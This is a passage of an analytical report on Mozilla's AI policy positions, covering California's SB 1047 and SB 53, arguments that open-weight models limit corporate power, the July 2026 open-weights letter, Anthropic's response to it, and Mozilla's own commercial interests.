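Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most highly cited researchers in machine learning, had supported the bill from the start. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Bengio argued that developers should properly test AI systems above a certain level of ability, and Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". They were endorsing the first version of the bill, but the final version kept the testing requirements and the power to sue. Andrews also quotes a supporter who complained that companies should not "grade their own homework" on safety when drug and aircraft makers may not.

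Parts of the bill would have served Mozilla's aim of holding companies accountable. The bill would have required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers to the state. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower protections. Mozilla's letter did not mention those protections.

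Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill were mostly different from Mozilla's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

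Newsom did not mention open source in his veto message. Mozilla had feared that the bill would cover too many small developers, whereas Newsom objected that it left out small models. A law that met his objection could have been worse for the small developers Mozilla wanted to protect. The two agreed more about context, since Mozilla and its partners at the Columbia Convening had also argued that a model's safety depends on the system around it. But Newsom rejected dealing with harms only as they arise, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

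### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier* (2025). SB 53 can help test Mozilla's objections because it still addresses catastrophes but relies mainly on disclosure.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes how the law works. A company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Smaller companies that use as much computing must publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. Both must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers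 and revives the plan for CalCompute. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

This design avoids most of what Mozilla disliked. Developers do not have to show that they took reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and the law does not forbid them to release a risky model, so they have much less reason to fear what others will do with their models' weights. The law also does not need a definition of open source. The state's technology department can recommend new thresholds, but only the legislature can adopt them.

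Some of the disputes over SB 1047 remain under SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted SB 53 to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unrelated parties have substantially modified, and they asked for more clarity about open source models. SB 53 also has no $100 million minimum, so as computing becomes cheaper, a start-up or university could pass 10^26 operations and take on light duties that SB 1047 would not have given it. Mozilla wrongly saw this problem in SB 1047's rules for training.

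SB 53 is also weaker than SB 1047 in the areas that mattered most to SB 1047's supporters. A company that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it may still comply with the law, and the legislature removed an independent audit requirement before passing the bill. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the committee listed Mozilla as neither a supporter nor an opponent.

In June 2026, the Mozilla Corporation joined Hugging Face, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in asking for changes to another California law, the AI Transparency Act. A proposed amendment would have made developers revoke the licences of users who did not meet certain obligations. The coalition objected that open source licences are meant to be permanent, and that the Act already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. Its objection was narrower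 than those to SB 1047, and it proposed letting developers notify users of good practice instead. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, disagreed with the coalition and thought the law was good on balance.

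## The argument that openness limits corporate power over AI

Mozilla also defends open models because it expects a few companies to control how people use AI unless others can build on models they don't have to rent. This reason would hold even if open models were no safer than closed ones.

### The browser precedent

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, returned to Mozilla's comparison with the browser market in *Owners, not renters* (January 2026). He wrote that Microsoft's Internet Explorer once held 95% of that market, so Microsoft decided how most people saw the web and on what terms others could build for it. Firefox, which was free and open source, cut that share to 55% within a few years. Krikorian expects AI agents, programs that search, filter and negotiate for people, to stand between users and the internet as browsers did. He argues that if a few companies own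 the agents, everyone else will have to rent them on terms the owners can change at any time.

He acknowledged that closed systems were winning because they were easier to use. A developer could get a prototype working in minutes through one company's paid interface, while the open alternatives were scattered across dozens of projects that rarely worked together. He thought openness would win only if it became the better deal for developers. His model was the free software behind much of the early web, such as the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, which developers could combine without a supplier's permission.

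The history supports Krikorian only in part. Firefox broke Microsoft's hold on the browser market, but Google's Chrome later came to dominate it, and Google builds Chrome largely from open source code. Krikorian mentioned in Artifacts' interview *Open it up* that Google made Android out of Linux. Open components help newcomers challenge a dominant company, but they also help a large company build the next dominant product cheaply.

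Firefox has also needed help from regulation. The European Union's Digital Markets Act required the largest platforms to offer people a choice of browser, and according to Mozilla's *Behind the Manifesto*, Firefox's daily users on Apple's iOS rose by 150% across the EU. Surman told US senators in 2023 that open source helped competition most when combined with strong rules against anti-competitive practices. The Mozilla Corporation also co-published the Open Markets Institute's *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, which urged governments to use competition policy before a few large companies dominated AI.

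### Rules that favour large companies

Mozilla worries that governments will accidentally protect the leading companies by creating what Surman called "regulatory moats". If a law made every developer buy an audit that costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend all of it.

Some rules favour closed models regardless of the cost of compliance. For example, if a rule required developers to be able to cut off any user who misbehaves, a company that publishes its model's weights could not comply, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can already do this.

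Lawmakers can spare small developers the cost of compliance by exempting them, as California did in different ways in SB 1047 and SB 53. But an exemption doesn't help a large company that wants to publish its model weights, and small developers depend on those weights. So Mozilla's argument is strongest against rules written as if developers keep control of every copy of their models.

Surman thought companies were already lobbying for rules that would exempt them or lock in their position. A few months later, the Mozilla Foundation accused many large technology companies of "vilifying" open approaches to favour their own models and cloud businesses. Surman did not want to exempt small or open source developers from regulation. He told the senators that binding rules could apply to them too, and that requiring every project to meet minimum standards of responsible release was different from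 banning open source.

### Shared components and public money

A company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can move it to another cloud provider if its current one raises prices. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, cited research that put the value of open source software to its users at over $8.8 trillion and estimated that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Those figures come from ordinary software, which costs little to copy or run, whereas a large AI model is free to copy but expensive to run.

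Mozilla (2026) reported in July that open models did about a third of real-world AI work but earned only 4% of the revenue. The usage figure appears to come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many competing models. Its data exclude what people type into ChatGPT and the requests that businesses send straight to a model's developer, so open models' share of all AI use is probably smaller.

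Krikorian treated the gap between usage and revenue as what companies are competing for. But if open models charged a twelfth as much for the same work, a third of the usage would bring in 4% of the revenue. Customers would have kept the difference, which is what competition is supposed to achieve. The low revenue is still a problem because somebody has to pay to train the next model.

Mozilla wants governments to fund some AI development. Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* argues that a market left to itself will neglect valuable but unprofitable work, such as using AI to detect illegal mining. Surman told Hendrix that he wanted an AI equivalent of public broadcasting or public highways, and saw California's CalCompute as an early step toward that. Switzerland has gone further, with a public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data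 and the training code, as Krikorian describes in the introduction to Mozilla's report on open source AI.

By June 2026 Surman was making this case to "middle powers", countries such as Canada that have substantial resources but no AI industry to match those of the United States or China. The US government had recently suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which, he wrote, unnerved governments and companies around the world. He welcomed Canada's strategy of prioritising open source AI, the EU's plans to favour open source in government purchasing, and a British fund for open source developers. Mozilla has also partnered with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, and describes the partnership as groundwork for cooperation between middle powers.

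The Mythos episode is a good reason for a government to keep some weights on its own machines, where no foreign ministry can withdraw them. It does not show that middle powers can build competitive models, and Surman gave no estimate of what that would cost. A project that depends on public funding can also lose its money after an election.

### The regulation Mozilla wants

Mozilla has mostly asked lawmakers to act on personal data, competition and public investment. In July 2024 Udbhav Tiwari, its director of global product policy, urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass a federal privacy law. According to Mozilla, he warned that without one, companies would compete by exploiting personal data, and he wanted them to collect as little of it as possible.

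Privacy law affects market power because companies with many users can train models on data their rivals lack. Surman told senators that social media companies might collect even more data to train models. Limits on collection would reduce that advantage in future, but they could also preserve it by stopping newcomers from gathering the data incumbents already have.

In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on AI policy, Mozilla supported the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give universities, researchers and small businesses computing power. It wanted governments to use open source models in their own work and called for better data on how much energy AI uses. It opposed export controls on open models and preferred "targeted and precise interventions" against particular harms. It also cited a report McKinsey produced with Mozilla, in which 60% of decision-makers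 said open source AI cost less to implement than proprietary tools.

Mozilla appears to have taken no public position on whether federal law should override state AI laws such as SB 53. This is surprising, given that it opposed California's SB 1047.

Mozilla also appears to have taken no position on the EU's revision of its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the revision in November 2025 to reduce the burden on companies, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint appeal with other rights groups, called on lawmakers to reject the revision for weakening the Act. Mozilla, Mistral and Hugging Face have asked European lawmakers to put openness at the core of their digital strategy, according to MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core*. That request does not show which of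 the Act's safeguards Mozilla would keep.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within ten days. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Within days, reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

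OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including administration adviser David Sacks replied that such warnings could lead to regulatory capture, with safety rules that mainly protect the largest companies from competitors.

On 24 July, Mozilla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 21 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and create competition among cloud and chip suppliers as well as model developers. They said customers could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. The signatories conceded "real and distinct risks" but thought defenders needed models comparable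 to those attackers use.

They asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation as a common technique and wanted laws aimed narrowly at its unlawful uses. The letter does not mention China.

OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among 32 signatories on 25 July, and Google joined that weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, shows that more than 270 organisations, including Amazon, had signed by 3 August. OpenAI's signature was in some tension with the views of its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, whom Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes as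 warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI and Google could sign easily because the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model.

Krikorian (2026) acknowledged in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that Mozilla was very different from many of the letter's other signatories and did not always agree with them. Mozilla signed because it believed in the letter's substance, above all the claim that openness may be an important path to safety. In September, Krikorian wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

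### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also feared cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop them, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

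Amodei wanted three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He rejected the idea that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thought an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. The signatories had written only that openness "may" be a path to safety, a more careful claim than he implied, but they stated flatly that open models strengthen defence.

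Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes those models good. He regarded distillation as a form of learning, and thought it hypocritical for a company that had paid a large settlement over pirated books to complain about it. He was right that Amodei's measures would affect open models even without a ban. The strongest open models come from China, and restricting their developers' access to chips and distillation would weaken or delay them. Mandatory testing is easier to reconcile with Mozilla's views, because in 2023 Surman had accepted minimum standards for every release.

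Krikorian replied to Amodei's older argument that developers of open models cannot cut off people who abuse the models. He wrote that a laboratory could only ever cut off its own customers, and that the people Amodei worried about "were never customers". That goes too far, since criminals do open accounts to use closed models and developers do ban them. Krikorian also noted that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, though he said this was not evidence of a conspiracy. He dates Amodei's warning to Congress to three years earlier, which weakens the suggestion.

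Mozilla has a better case against the power that closed release gives a developer. The Next Web describes Anthropic's alternative, Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access to the company's hacking models so they can fix their own software. That may well be the safer way to introduce a dangerous tool, but it also lets one company decide which hospitals, banks and governments can defend themselves first.

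### Who supplies the chips, the cloud and the models

The main objection to Mozilla's argument comes from "Open (For Business)", a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker. They argued that a few large companies still control the resources needed to build and run AI at scale, so publishing a model does little by itself to spread power. Surman linked to the paper when he warned senators about companies that use openness as a facade.

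Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it fills 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good laptop has. Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Most organisations that want to run such a model must rent machines, often from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, and often with Nvidia chips. Shepard (2026) pointed out that wider adoption of open-weight models could increase Nvidia's sales. Krikorian accepted in January that computing power "remains the choke point".

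Open weights still give customers bargaining power over the companies that run models, but much less over the companies that make the chips. Any cloud company with suitable machines can offer the same model, so customers can compare prices and switch. Customers who want to avoid the cloud can use a weaker model. Mozilla's report found that the best model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a general index of ability, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Such models may be good enough for routine work.

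The supply of models is also concentrated. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Krikorian told Artifacts that this was a concentration risk, as was the fact that the closed providers were all American. A country that switches from an American closed model to a Chinese open one gains a copy that nobody can take away, but it still relies on a foreign company for the next version. When asked who might build open models in future, Krikorian suggested governments, hardware companies such as Samsung, firms that sell AI infrastructure, and the leading laboratories themselves. Except for governments, these would mostly give models away to sell something else, which is close to what Widder and colleagues had warned about.

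Krikorian also thinks power is moving from models to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what an agent can see, remember and do. He compares harness users to farmers who bought a tractor while the manufacturer kept the keys to its software. A company could build its harness around an open-weight model and still trap customers by storing their history in a form no rival can use. A reader of the interview argued that sponsored product recommendations by chatbots, one of Krikorian's examples, usually come from the software around the model, so publishing the weights would not reveal the sponsorship. Krikorian advises developers to store an agent's memory in portable formats and keep a second model ready, but legal protection for open weights would not ensure either.

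### Mozilla's own interests

Mozilla campaigns against concentrated power but depends largely on Google for its income. In his 2024 interview with Hendrix, Surman replied that Firefox lets people choose any search engine, that Google is the one they want, and that Mozilla was developing other sources of income. According to RTTNews, he believes Mozilla and Google share an interest in keeping the web open.

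The conflict was most obvious in the US government's case against Google over search. In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that some of the proposed remedies could weaken independent browsers. Fewer independent browsers would mean less competition, but Mozilla was also defending its main source of income. There is less sign of Google's influence on Mozilla's AI positions. Mozilla signed the July letter before Google did, and it supports the Digital Markets Act, which restricts Google.

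Mozilla's AI investments and tools give it a more direct interest in open models. On 16 September 2026, Mozilla (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral, the French developer which had also signed the July letter. Smart Window, an AI feature that Mozilla was testing in Firefox, would offer Mistral Small 4 as one of its models to users in the United States and Canada, and would expand to France.

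The announcement of the Mistral partnership gives no financial terms. Mozilla says it can "recommend Mistral without removing user choice", since people can still pick other models. A sceptic could answer that Firefox is steering users towards a favoured partner, as it does with Google search. The partnership cannot explain why Mozilla began supporting openness three years earlier, but it gives Mozilla another reason to continue.

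Sacks and others dismissed Anthropic's concerns because restrictions on open models would help its business. By the same reasoning, one could dismiss Nvidia's letter and Mozilla's reasons for signing it. Mozilla's interests are a good reason to check its figures, including the claim that open models account for a third of the world's AI work. But whatever those interests are, a customer with its own copy of a model can leave a supplier that raises its prices, provided another company has the machines to run the model.
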